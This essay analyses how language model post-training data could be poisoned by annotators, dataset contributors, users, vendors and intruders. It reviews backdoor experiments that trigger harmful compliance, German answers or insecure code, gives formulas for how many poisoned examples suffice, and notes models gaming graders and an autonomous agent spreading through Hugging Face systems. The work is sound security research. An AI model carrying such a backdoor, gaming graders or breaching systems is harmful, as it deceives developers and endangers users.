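The attack that Rando and Tramèr studied requires one person to control both the label and the prompt, which contains the trigger. They point out that a developer could have different people write the prompts and label the responses, which Bai and colleagues had not tried. These jobs are already separate when the prompts come from users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. A malicious rater on that project could reverse judgements whenever a chosen subject came up, but to get a secret phrase into the prompts, they would need to submit it themselves as a user and then hope to be assigned those conversations to rate.

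A malicious annotator may have to falsify more than one label to get a false preference into the training data. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful response, so a saboteur would have picked the safer one. For the Llama 2 safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and Meta excluded every pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe. An annotator who preferred an unsafe response to a safe one would also have had to falsify the safety record to keep the pair in the training data.

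Annotators have the most control when they write the responses themselves. For Llama 2, they wrote both the prompt and the answer in a set of 27,540 SFT examples. An equal share per annotator at InstructGPT's scale is only 318 examples, but Ouyang and colleagues sometimes built several training examples from one contractor-written instruction, so a single bad instruction could have ended up in several examples. The Llama 3 data includes edited responses, which give annotators similar control over preference training. An annotator who may edit the preferred response could carry out the rewriting attack that Fu and colleagues tested.

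Current expert work involves far fewer items per person. On Katya's first project, workers wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers, and each task took several hours. At two tasks a day, a worker would produce 100 items in 50 days, or 0.1 percent of the example pipeline's SFT set. That is still within the range Wan and colleagues used in their experiments. The criteria may matter more than the number of items suggests, because if a developer uses them to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, one dishonest list affects every attempt at that task.

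Annotators seldom choose their assignments. OpenAssistant volunteers could pick a type of task or accept a random one, but a lottery decided which of their prompts became conversations. Mercor's managers didn't tell Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her next offer from the company was for different work, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, and came with 45 minutes' notice of the training session. Such conditions would make it hard to plan the sabotage of a particular company's safety data.

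The developer may also concentrate an annotator's work in one part of the dataset. Meta used separate guidelines for safety annotation and trained a separate reward model for safety. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions and professional experience for code, which concentrated those annotators' work in 4,918 science pairs and 8,857 code pairs. InstructGPT's contractors marked 6.9 percent of the ranking prompts, or about 2,300, as sensitive. If OpenAI had given one contractor only sensitive prompts, an ordinary share of 830 prompts would have covered more than a third of them.

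### Identity checks and extra accounts

Mercor makes it difficult for one person to run two accounts. Katya had an on-camera interview with an AI system, and before she could start she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. A second account would need a second person willing to go through the same process. Entry tests add to the effort. Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators four tests, and OpenAI looked for contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time on which texts were sensitive. None of this stops several real people from colluding, or one person from paying others for the use of their accounts. A background check also can't detect an intention to mislabel data, and a saboteur can pass an entry test by answering honestly.

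Monitoring after hiring probably limits one person's output more than screening before hiring does. An annotator could use AI to complete many times more items than they could by hand, and contractors do use it despite the rules. One told Cox that colleagues did so "all the time" and that companies regularly dismissed people for it. Reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for signs such as work that arrives too quickly. Such checks put some limit on d, the daily pace, though nobody has published how many people go undetected. The European privacy group Noyb is filing complaints about how Outlier tracks its workers, according to Euronews.

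Volunteer projects are more vulnerable to one person using several accounts, because they depend on making it easy to join. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete everything a user had submitted, but someone with ten accounts would have lost only the submissions from accounts the moderators noticed.

### A contractor who chose the worst answers

Cox interviewed an actual malicious annotator, whereas most discussions treat such annotators as hypothetical. The contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told him that they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about the work when they began it.

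The interview is good evidence on motive. Nobody had to bribe or recruit this person, and they apparently needed no technical knowledge. Resentment of the work or the industry may be enough, and in a workforce of many thousands, others very likely feel the same way. But this is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show how common such sabotage is.

Cox's article does not establish how many responses the contractor misjudged, which companies received them, or whether a reviewer corrected them before training. The contractor doubted that the misjudgments made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

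They were probably right about this kind of sabotage. Suppose they had made 3,000 judgements in the example pipeline, all at random. About half would have been correct by chance, leaving 1,500 wrong labels in a million, or 0.15 percent. Honest annotators are far more inconsistent than that. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Choosing the worse response every time would double the wrong labels to 0.3 percent, which is still small compared with ordinary disagreement.

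This reasoning does not apply to a backdoor, because honest labels do little to counteract a trigger that no one else uses. The contractor did not describe a backdoor, so their experience doesn't show whether 3,000 targeted pairs, or 300, would work.

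## How much could a dataset contributor, a user or a data vendor supply?

A single user can probably get a few hundred items into training. A data vendor, or the publisher of a dataset that developers reuse, can supply most of a slice of the training data. An individual annotator falls between these, supplying about 0.3 percent of the example pipeline's preference data. A user usually controls a prompt and perhaps a vote, while a vendor may write whole examples and the rules for marking them.

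### Dataset contributors

A dataset contributor may supply anything from a task or a few messages in a shared collection to an entire dataset, so a single figure for all contributors would mean little.

The best-documented shared collection is *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 1,616 language tasks with about 5 million instances through an open call on GitHub. Its 88 contributors, including students doing a class project, each supplied an average of 18 tasks and about 57,000 instances, or 1.1 percent of the collection. The average task had 3,106 instances. The organisers capped each task at 6,500, so a single task could make up at most about 0.13 percent of the collection.

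Each submission first had to pass an automatic test for missing fields, duplicates and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed it, usually over four to six rounds. They mainly checked that the instruction was clear and sufficient, and nobody had to read all 3,000 answers. A patient contributor could probably have mixed false answers with true ones. Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples with correct labels, which a reviewer would have had little reason to reject.

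Developers train on only a sample of the instances that contributors submit. If the example pipeline drew its 100,000 SFT examples evenly from the 1,616 tasks, each task would supply about 62 examples and the average contributor about 1,140. To get 100 poisoned examples into training, that contributor would have to poison nearly 9 percent of their submissions. They would also need to have contributed the tasks that the attack uses. Wan and colleagues spread the poison over five tasks in one attack and 36 in another, while the average contributor had only 18.

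Developers also combine collections with one another. Google trained its FLAN-PaLM model on more than a thousand open datasets, as Wan and colleagues note, so the average dataset made up less than 0.1 percent of the mix. Newer recipes are less even. These are some of the sources that Ettinger and colleagues used for the SFT mix of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model:

| Source | Examples | Share of the mix | Share of its category | What its publisher could control |
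|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3, mathematics | 752,997 | 33% | 79% of mathematics and science | prompts and most responses |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | 104,569 | 4.6% | 11% of mathematics and science | prompts and responses |
| WildChat | 83,054 | 3.7% | 19% of chat and instruction following | prompts |
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 1.8% | 46% of safety | prompts |
| OpenAssistant | 6,800 | 0.3% | 1.5% of chat and instruction following | prompts |

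The last column depends on whether the developers kept the published responses. Ettinger and colleagues had another model write new responses to the chat and safety prompts, but they kept the published SYNTHETIC-2 responses and the OpenThoughts3 mathematics solutions that were complete. The publisher of OpenThoughts3 could therefore have written a third of the examples in the mix. Those examples used only about 47,000 distinct prompts, each repeated 16 times with different solutions. By contrast, the 13,500 OpenAssistant volunteers supplied an average of half a prompt each.

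These publishers are mostly research groups with reputations to lose, and researchers at the Allen Institute, which makes Olmo, helped create WildJailbreak. An outsider who wanted a share like WildJailbreak's would have to break in, recruit an insider or publish a new dataset that developers chose to use. Anyone can upload a dataset of almost any size to Hugging Face, the main public host for such data, but it has no effect unless a developer chooses it. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate sources by training on up to 100,000 examples from each category. They generally found that each source improved at least one score, so an attacker would probably have to offer useful data with a little poison in it.

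Once one developer has used a dataset, others may reuse it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier Allen Institute project, released its SFT mixture publicly, and Olmo 3 reuses its safety prompts and some of its chat prompts. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, a West African language, whose training reuses a preference dataset released with Olmo 3. That dataset has about 260,000 pairs, 27,284 of them from WildChat. A prompt that someone once typed into WildChat's chatbot could therefore reach several models without further effort by its author, although each developer's filters might remove it.

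### Users

Chatbot users can contribute to the training data through their votes (thumbs up or thumbs down) or through the conversations that a developer keeps. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who has only an ordinary account. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the response. The attacker can still teach the model something it would not normally say, by writing a prompt that makes it give a false answer about half the time and voting for that answer when it appears.

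Most of their experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and mixed the poisoned votes with ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback. They trained mainly with KTO, a relative of DPO that suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single responses marked good or bad. The standard set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

| What the attacker wanted | Test | Poisoned examples | All examples | Success |
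|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| Belief in false financial news | multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| Belief in false financial news | multiple choice | 100 | 10,100 | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | open-ended | 200 | 2,000 | 60% |
| Belief in false facts | open-ended | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% |

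The third row matters most for a realistic attacker, since one person could cast 100 votes and the clean data outnumbered them a hundred to one. But a multiple-choice test includes the false answer among its options, and real users' questions seldom do. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the false facts, the model reverted to its original answers even after training on as many as 2,000 poisoned examples. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect was about 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, which seems generous.

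The attack takes few conversations. In a separate check, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43 percent of the time when prompted this way. If only the votes for that answer counted, an attacker would need about 230 conversations to produce 100 of them, perhaps a few days' work. Under a limit of 200 items per account, like the one OpenAI set on InstructGPT prompts, one account could produce about 86 such votes.

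In the example pipeline, 200 votes would be 0.02 percent of the preference data if each counted as one pair, and 0.4 percent of the safety slice if all were about safety. Ten accounts casting 200 votes each would raise these shares to 0.2 and 4 percent. The real shares depend on how many votes a developer uses, which is harder to determine. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o as evidence that companies train on user feedback, but this evidence does not establish how many votes go into an update, how many come from each user or which ones the company discards. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

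Someone whose conversations end up in a public log has less control. A person with 200 prompts in the Olmo 3 SFT mix would have supplied 0.24 percent of its WildChat prompts and 0.009 percent of the whole mix, but none of the responses. Ettinger and colleagues also removed or reduced topics they considered irrelevant, such as requests for images. Before training the larger model, they applied another filter that cut the WildChat prompts by a further 8 percent.

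### Data vendors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not publish lists of their data suppliers, so outsiders don't know how many each one uses. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as established providers, alongside a growing number of specialised start-ups. The same firm often serves competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all been Mercor customers. Куликова, writing for a Russian business site, reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival firms have criticised Mercor for also selling training data to Chinese clients.

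Vendors now deliver much more than comparisons. The workers interviewed for 凤凰网 wrote prompts that a model could not yet handle, ideal answers, and step-by-step accounts of how they reached them. Others wrote rubrics (lists of criteria for marking a response) or checked colleagues' rubrics. Some teams spent days inventing a company, with a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts, which another team used to set problems for a model.

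A vendor can control a slice of the training data because developers buy data by subject. A laboratory that wants legal reasoning or refusals of dangerous requests may give the whole job to one firm, which recruits a few hundred people for it. That firm might then supply only 1 or 2 percent of all the training data but close to 100 percent of the slice. Size alone does not give a vendor this control. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), but for work on many different subjects.

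Checks on the data may not be independent of the vendor. Barber and Denain report that customers pay vendors partly for quality control. At Mercor, other workers review each completed task. This can catch a dishonest annotator, but it is much less useful against a dishonest manager or an intruder who edits the files after the review.

Annotators seldom know whose model they are training, which is one of the main obstacles to sabotaging a particular developer's safety data. Senior staff at the vendor do know, and an intruder could find out from its records.

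Developers can limit this exposure by splitting a slice between several firms or building the data themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Interviewees said developers did this to avoid vendors' margins, keep training plans confidential and use expertise they already had. The interviewees did not cite protection from poisoning, although in-house work would help with that too.

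### Rubrics and training environments

For reinforcement learning, vendors sell tasks and environments. An environment is the setting a model works in, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. A task adds a request and a grader, which may be a program or a language model with a rubric. Whoever supplies the grader decides which of the model's responses earn a reward, without writing any of them.

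Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000, and vendors' contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. A $1 million contract would therefore buy roughly 500 to 5,000 tasks, if all the money went on tasks. That would be 0.5 to 5 percent of a set as large as Olmo 3's 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts. Such a contract would still be a small part of a big laboratory's spending. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and $1 million a quarter is less than 0.4 percent of that.

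One altered environment can affect many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program or an online shop might support hundreds of tasks, whereas coding environments more often contain just one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each to train ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI can reuse the copies for future models, and it feeds records of earlier runs back into other stages of training. A fault in one copy could therefore affect later models too. It could also affect other companies' models, because vendors sell many environments to several customers. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much.

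Some data has an obvious sole supplier. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the payment and shopping companies Stripe and Shopify. They think the partners often help build environments or tasks around their own products, though the details are not public. Such a partner might supply almost everything the model learns about using its product. Users can also contribute to tasks, since developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn user data into training problems.

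The main obstacle for an attacker is that buyers already look for bad graders. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, and the interviewees called resistance to this the most important sign of quality. One founder described "many many iterations" of checking. Those checks could expose a deliberate loophole, but accidental faults are so common that the buyer would probably report it as a bug rather than suspect sabotage. A rubric that grades correctly except on a rare subject would be harder to notice, because a model that exploits grading flaws would not necessarily reveal it.

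### Breaches in 2026

Intruders have broken into a major data vendor and the main public host for datasets. In each case there is evidence of copying or unauthorised access, but none that training data was altered.

The vendor was Mercor. In spring 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. The code collected passwords and other credentials before it was discovered a few hours later. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to Nolan, another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

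*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The main worry was that the intruders had learned how Mercor's customers train their models. Nolan describes theft and exposure but doesn't mention changed data, which is only moderately reassuring. An extortion gang has every reason to advertise what it has stolen, but a saboteur would keep quiet, and a few hundred edited records are much harder to notice than a leak.

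The Hugging Face breach began when someone uploaded a dataset that ran malicious code when the company's servers processed it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent system then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend in July. It gained access to some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents gained write access to some code repositories, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. An intruder with write access to popular public datasets could poison as much data as all of their publishers combined.

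A breach at a shared supplier can affect several developers, whether the supplier provides training data or another service. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that one outside firm had been involved in security tests that went wrong at all three companies.

### A measured estimate from web data

Most of the figures for users and vendors rest on assumptions about how much of what an attacker submits reaches training. For pretraining, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this instead. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them, and they split the chance of success into stages:

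P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text is captured) × P(page survives filters).

They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid posting anything harmful, they put their text into stored copies of those pages in place of real comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments. Filters like those used for Olmo 3's pretraining data then kept 5.5 percent of the pages concerned. The product is

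0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, the number of documents Souly and colleagues had found enough for a backdoor in pretraining. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The 190,000 includes pages with no comment section, so an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 comments, provided the sites accepted them. The same method showed that text in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the crawler did not capture it.

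The same approach would work for post-training, with different stages:

expected poison count = attempts × P(wanted item is produced) × P(developer selects it) × P(it survives filters).

Suppose a user has 200 conversations and gets the wanted answer in 43 percent of them, the developer trains on one vote in ten, and filters remove half of the poisoned votes. That user would supply about 4 poisoned examples (200 × 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.5). Supplying 100 would take about 4,650 conversations, or 24 accounts with a limit of 200 each. Of these figures, only the 43 percent was measured. Graf and colleagues could measure all their stages because the web archive and the filters are public. Commercial feedback logs are not public, but a developer could run the same test privately by planting harmless marked votes and counting how many reach the training set.

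For a vendor, the selection term is probably close to 1, because a customer who has paid for data intends to use it. For someone who uploads a dataset, the expected count can be misleading. If a dataset of 5,000 examples has a 1 percent chance of being adopted, the expected count is 50, but the attacker will get either none or thousands.

### Budgets in the example pipeline

The table converts these cases to the example pipeline. "Documented" means that a source gives the number or proportion behind the figure, even though the pipeline is invented. The contributor rows use the proportions in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which has 76 types of task and about 21 tasks per type. Someone whose 18 tasks all belonged to one type of average size would supply 86 percent of that type. The publisher's row covers only prompts and uses WildJailbreak's 47 percent share of the safety prompts in Olmo 3's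 DPO data. The count for a user with one account is OpenAI's old limit on prompts, applied here to votes.

All the counts are maximums before any filtering. In practice, a vendor is limited by how much data it will risk changing, so the table also includes a case in which an intruder alters only 1% of the safety pairs.

| Attacker | Data | Count | Share of whole set | Share of slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
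| Annotator who works only on safety | preference pairs | 3,000 (assumed) | 0.3% (assumed) | 6% of safety pairs (assumed) |
| Contributor of one task | SFT examples | 62 (documented) | 0.06% (documented) | 100% of that task (documented) |
| Average contributor to a shared collection | SFT examples | 1,140 (documented) | 1.1% (documented) | 86% of one task type (assumed) |
| Publisher of the largest safety dataset | prompts for preference pairs | 23,600 (documented) | 2.4% (documented) | 47% of safety pairs (documented) |
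| User with one account | votes, counted as pairs | 200 (documented) | 0.02% (documented) | 0.4% of safety pairs (assumed) |
| User with ten accounts | votes, counted as pairs | 2,000 (assumed) | 0.2% (assumed) | 4% of safety pairs (assumed) |
| Intruder at a vendor with the whole safety contract | preference pairs | 500 (assumed) | 0.05% (assumed) | 1% of safety pairs (assumed) |
| Vendor with half of the safety contract | preference pairs | 25,000 (assumed) | 2.5% (assumed) | 50% of safety pairs (assumed) |

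## Does success depend on the share or the number of poisoned examples?

For a backdoor planted through SFT, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data, at least in datasets of up to 100,000 examples. An attacker who can supply a hundred complete examples would then threaten a large developer about as much as a small one. There is less evidence for this when the dataset also contains many clean refusals, and the main experiment on preference data does not separate the effect of number from the effect of share. The share probably does matter for poison that makes a model worse at everything.

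### 250 documents in pretraining

The largest experiments on this question concern pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. They tested a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for every setting and extra runs that gave the two smallest models half or double the usual text.

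The experiments measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

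The 13-billion-parameter model was larger than the smallest model and also trained on more data. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution. Comparing the runs with half and double the text separates the effect of data from that of model size, because only the amount of text changes. That change also had little effect, though the runs cover only a fourfold range.

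Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates between 0.1 and 5 percent gave similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into one batch (the group of examples processed before each update of the model) made each one less effective. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the number of poisoned examples predicts success partly because each scattered example adds another such update.

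### Up to 100,000 examples in fine-tuning

For SFT, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. They repeated this attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and, in a second attack, trained that model to answer in German when the trigger appeared. They used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for one pass over each.

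The German backdoor passed 80 percent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 percent of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

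For Llama, they fitted an equation to the results. With p for the poison count and N for the size of the whole dataset,

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^p).

Setting the success rate to s and solving for p gives

p = [ln ln N − ln ln(0.86 / s)] / ln(1 / 0.86).

The dataset size enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 examples to 1,000,000 doubles ln N, and that adds just ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.86), or 4.6, poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 percent the equation gives:

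| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples needed | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |
| 1,000,000 (ten times the largest set tested) | 35 | 0.0035% |

These numbers are rough estimates. The equation can't predict a compliance rate above 86 percent, yet one model, with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000, complied 96 percent of the time. A similar equation for the German backdoor gives 32 to 37 examples, well short of the 50 to 90 observed. Rounding may explain that gap, since the published constant is 0.9 and 0.94 would give 54 to 63. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results.

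The number of poisoned examples needed is also "near-constant" only when the training method stays the same. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90, a bigger change than the one caused by using a hundred times as much clean data. The attacker usually cannot know the learning rate. The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread through the run. Putting a hundred or more poisoned examples at the end also worked, unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. The effect of poison at the start mostly wore off as clean training continued.

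Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a milder kind of poison, in which the response to a harmful request was only a single word of agreement. About 50 such examples were enough for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The models then agreed nearly every time they saw the trigger, and went on to give a harmful answer in 60 to 80 percent of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to agree after about 50 examples, but it stopped after that one word, so the poison did not produce a working jailbreak.

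### One clean refusal for every poisoned example

The Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many clean refusals as poisoned examples, which limits what one can conclude from it. A run with 50 poisoned examples had 50 refusals of other harmful requests, and harmless instructions made up the remaining 900 or 99,900 examples. As the dataset grew a hundredfold, the overall poison rate fell from 5 to 0.05 percent, but the rate among harmful requests stayed at one half.

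So the experiment shows that harmless instructions do not dilute this kind of backdoor. It does not show what additional refusals would do. Refusals are the clean examples that most directly oppose the attack, and a real dataset would have many more of them. If safety data made up 4 percent of the example pipeline's SFT set, as it roughly does for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, there would be 4,000 safety examples, or 80 for each of the attacker's 50 examples.

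Tan and colleagues used the same one-to-one design, so their agreement with Souly and colleagues does not help settle this point. In one variant, they removed every harmful prompt from the training data, along with the refusals. The model then needed about 150 poisoned examples to agree reliably, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to only about 20 percent of triggered requests. Removing the competing refusals did not make the attack easy, but removing the harmful prompts from the poison probably had a larger effect.

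The German backdoor is a better test of dilution than the headline experiment because its clean data consisted of questions with English answers, the behaviour the poison had to override. Souly and colleagues let the ratio of clean to poisoned examples vary. There were 10 to 20 clean examples for each poisoned one in the set of 1,000, and between 1,100 and 2,000 in the set of 100,000, yet the number of poisoned examples needed stayed between 50 and 90. This is good evidence that competition from clean examples of the same kind doesn't necessarily defeat a backdoor. The result may not extend to backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because developers train models very hard to refuse those requests but don't train them to resist answering in German.

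### When clean refusals far outnumber the poison

Sanderson and colleagues provide a check with harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusals in their SFT set, so there were 49 clean refusals for each poisoned example instead of one. After a single training pass, the model complied with more than 90 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent. They measured this before preference training. When the preference data was clean, that training deactivated the backdoor but did not erase it.

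The equation fitted to the Llama results gives 33 poisoned examples for 80 percent success in a dataset of 24,500. Sanderson and colleagues used 90 and got a somewhat higher success rate. Even if they needed all 90, having 49 times as many refusals per poisoned example would have less than tripled the number required. The comparison is loose because the models and the ways of judging success differ. The learning-rate result also shows that training details alone can produce a gap of this size.

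The results from this baseline are equally consistent with success depending on the number of poisoned examples (90) or on their share of the slice (2 percent). Separating the two explanations would require keeping the 90 poisoned examples and raising the number of refusals from 4,500 to, say, 45,000. Sanderson and colleagues varied only the amount of poison, testing 0, 0.5 and 2 percent in this baseline.

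The extra refusals might not weaken the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe backdoors that get stronger as clean data increases. They took 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written while instructed to use only German, and paired them with prompts that all contained the same name. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, never answered in German after training on these lists alone, even when it trained for as many steps as it did on the largest mixture. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without the name, Qwen3-8B answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Adding general instruction data instead of the ordinary lists had no such effect.

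Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing there links the German to the name in particular. The ordinary lists have the task without the name and without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that could account for it. They express this in a simple regression model:

strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c / p + c / (a + q × m)).

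Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean examples, q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poison, and a and c are constants. As similar clean data accumulates, the last term shrinks towards zero and the strength approaches 1 / (1 + c / p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

Clean refusals could play the same role in an attack on safety training. They differ from the poisoned examples only in the trigger and the response, so they would teach the model to give harmful answers only when the trigger is present. This is an inference from a rather different setting, because the number lists contained no visible German, whereas an attacker targeting refusals would supply openly harmful answers.

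The effect has a limit that depends on both the number of poisoned examples and how much clean data dilutes them. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18 percent of the time by the end of training, and 1,500 produced them 70 percent of the time. With 500 poisoned lists and 200,000 clean ones, the best result in two runs was 2 percent. Clarke and colleagues connect this to how often a batch contains any poison. At their batch size of 128, 500 poisoned lists among 200,000 clean ones come to about one poisoned example for every three batches. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked at 400,000 clean ones, or about one poisoned example for every two batches.

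That limit cannot be a general rule. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so 34 poisoned examples in 100,000 amount to one for every 92 batches, yet the fitted equation still gives 80 percent success. This is plausibly because an openly harmful answer teaches the model much more than a number list with a faint statistical trace of German.

### Why a repeated example is not a new one

Rando and Tramèr suggest, based on one comparison, that the poison rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts the model sees. At a poison rate of 3 percent, their backdoor did not survive one epoch of PPO (one pass through the prompts). It did appear after two epochs, but it was weaker than the backdoor from 5 percent poison and one epoch, even though the model had seen more poisoned prompts in the two-epoch run.

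| | 3% poison, two epochs | 5% poison, one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct poisoned pairs | about 1,280 | about 2,130 |
| Poisoned prompts seen during PPO | about 2,550 | about 2,130 |
| Triggered test pairs where the reward model preferred the safe response | 38.2% | 28.2% |

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the 5 percent run had about 850 more distinct poisoned pairs as well as a higher poison rate. Only its number of exposures was lower. Its reward model was also more thoroughly corrupted, as the last row shows. A second epoch of PPO cannot make up for that difference, because the reward model has finished training by then.

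Repeating a prompt helps an attacker less than adding a new one if the backdoor is meant to work on any request. The second epoch reuses the same 1,280 prompts, while 850 additional prompts would cover more topics and phrasings. The second epoch still helps somewhat, because the model generates a new answer to each prompt and the reward model scores it.

The effect of repeating poisoned examples varies between experiments. Clarke and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, and got German answers 72 and 77 percent of the time in two sets of runs. Training for one epoch on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, with nearly the same number of updates, gave 84 percent. Ten times as many distinct examples therefore raised the rate only modestly. In older experiments by Wan and colleagues, with 100 poisoned examples, the larger models changed most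 after three to six epochs. An attacker who can insert only a few examples may thus depend on how long the developer chooses to train.

A direct test of Rando and Tramèr's claim would hold the 2,130 poisoned pairs fixed and add clean pairs until the poison rate fell from 5 percent to 3 percent or lower. If the backdoor survived, the number of poisoned pairs would be a better predictor of success than their share. Rando and Tramèr used a single public dataset and did not run this test.

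### Larger models

Developers who use more data usually train larger models too, and the increase in model size may make a fixed number of poisoned examples more effective, independently of dilution. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. The researchers tried to remove refusals, to give the model a political slant, and to make it write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year.

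Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour more readily, though this trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family. The evidence for the trend was weaker in the insecure code attack, the only one of the three with a trigger. In the attack on refusals, the clean data consisted of passages from books, so every harmful request in the training set had a harmful answer. This slice rate of 100 percent favours the attacker even more than the one-to-one design does.

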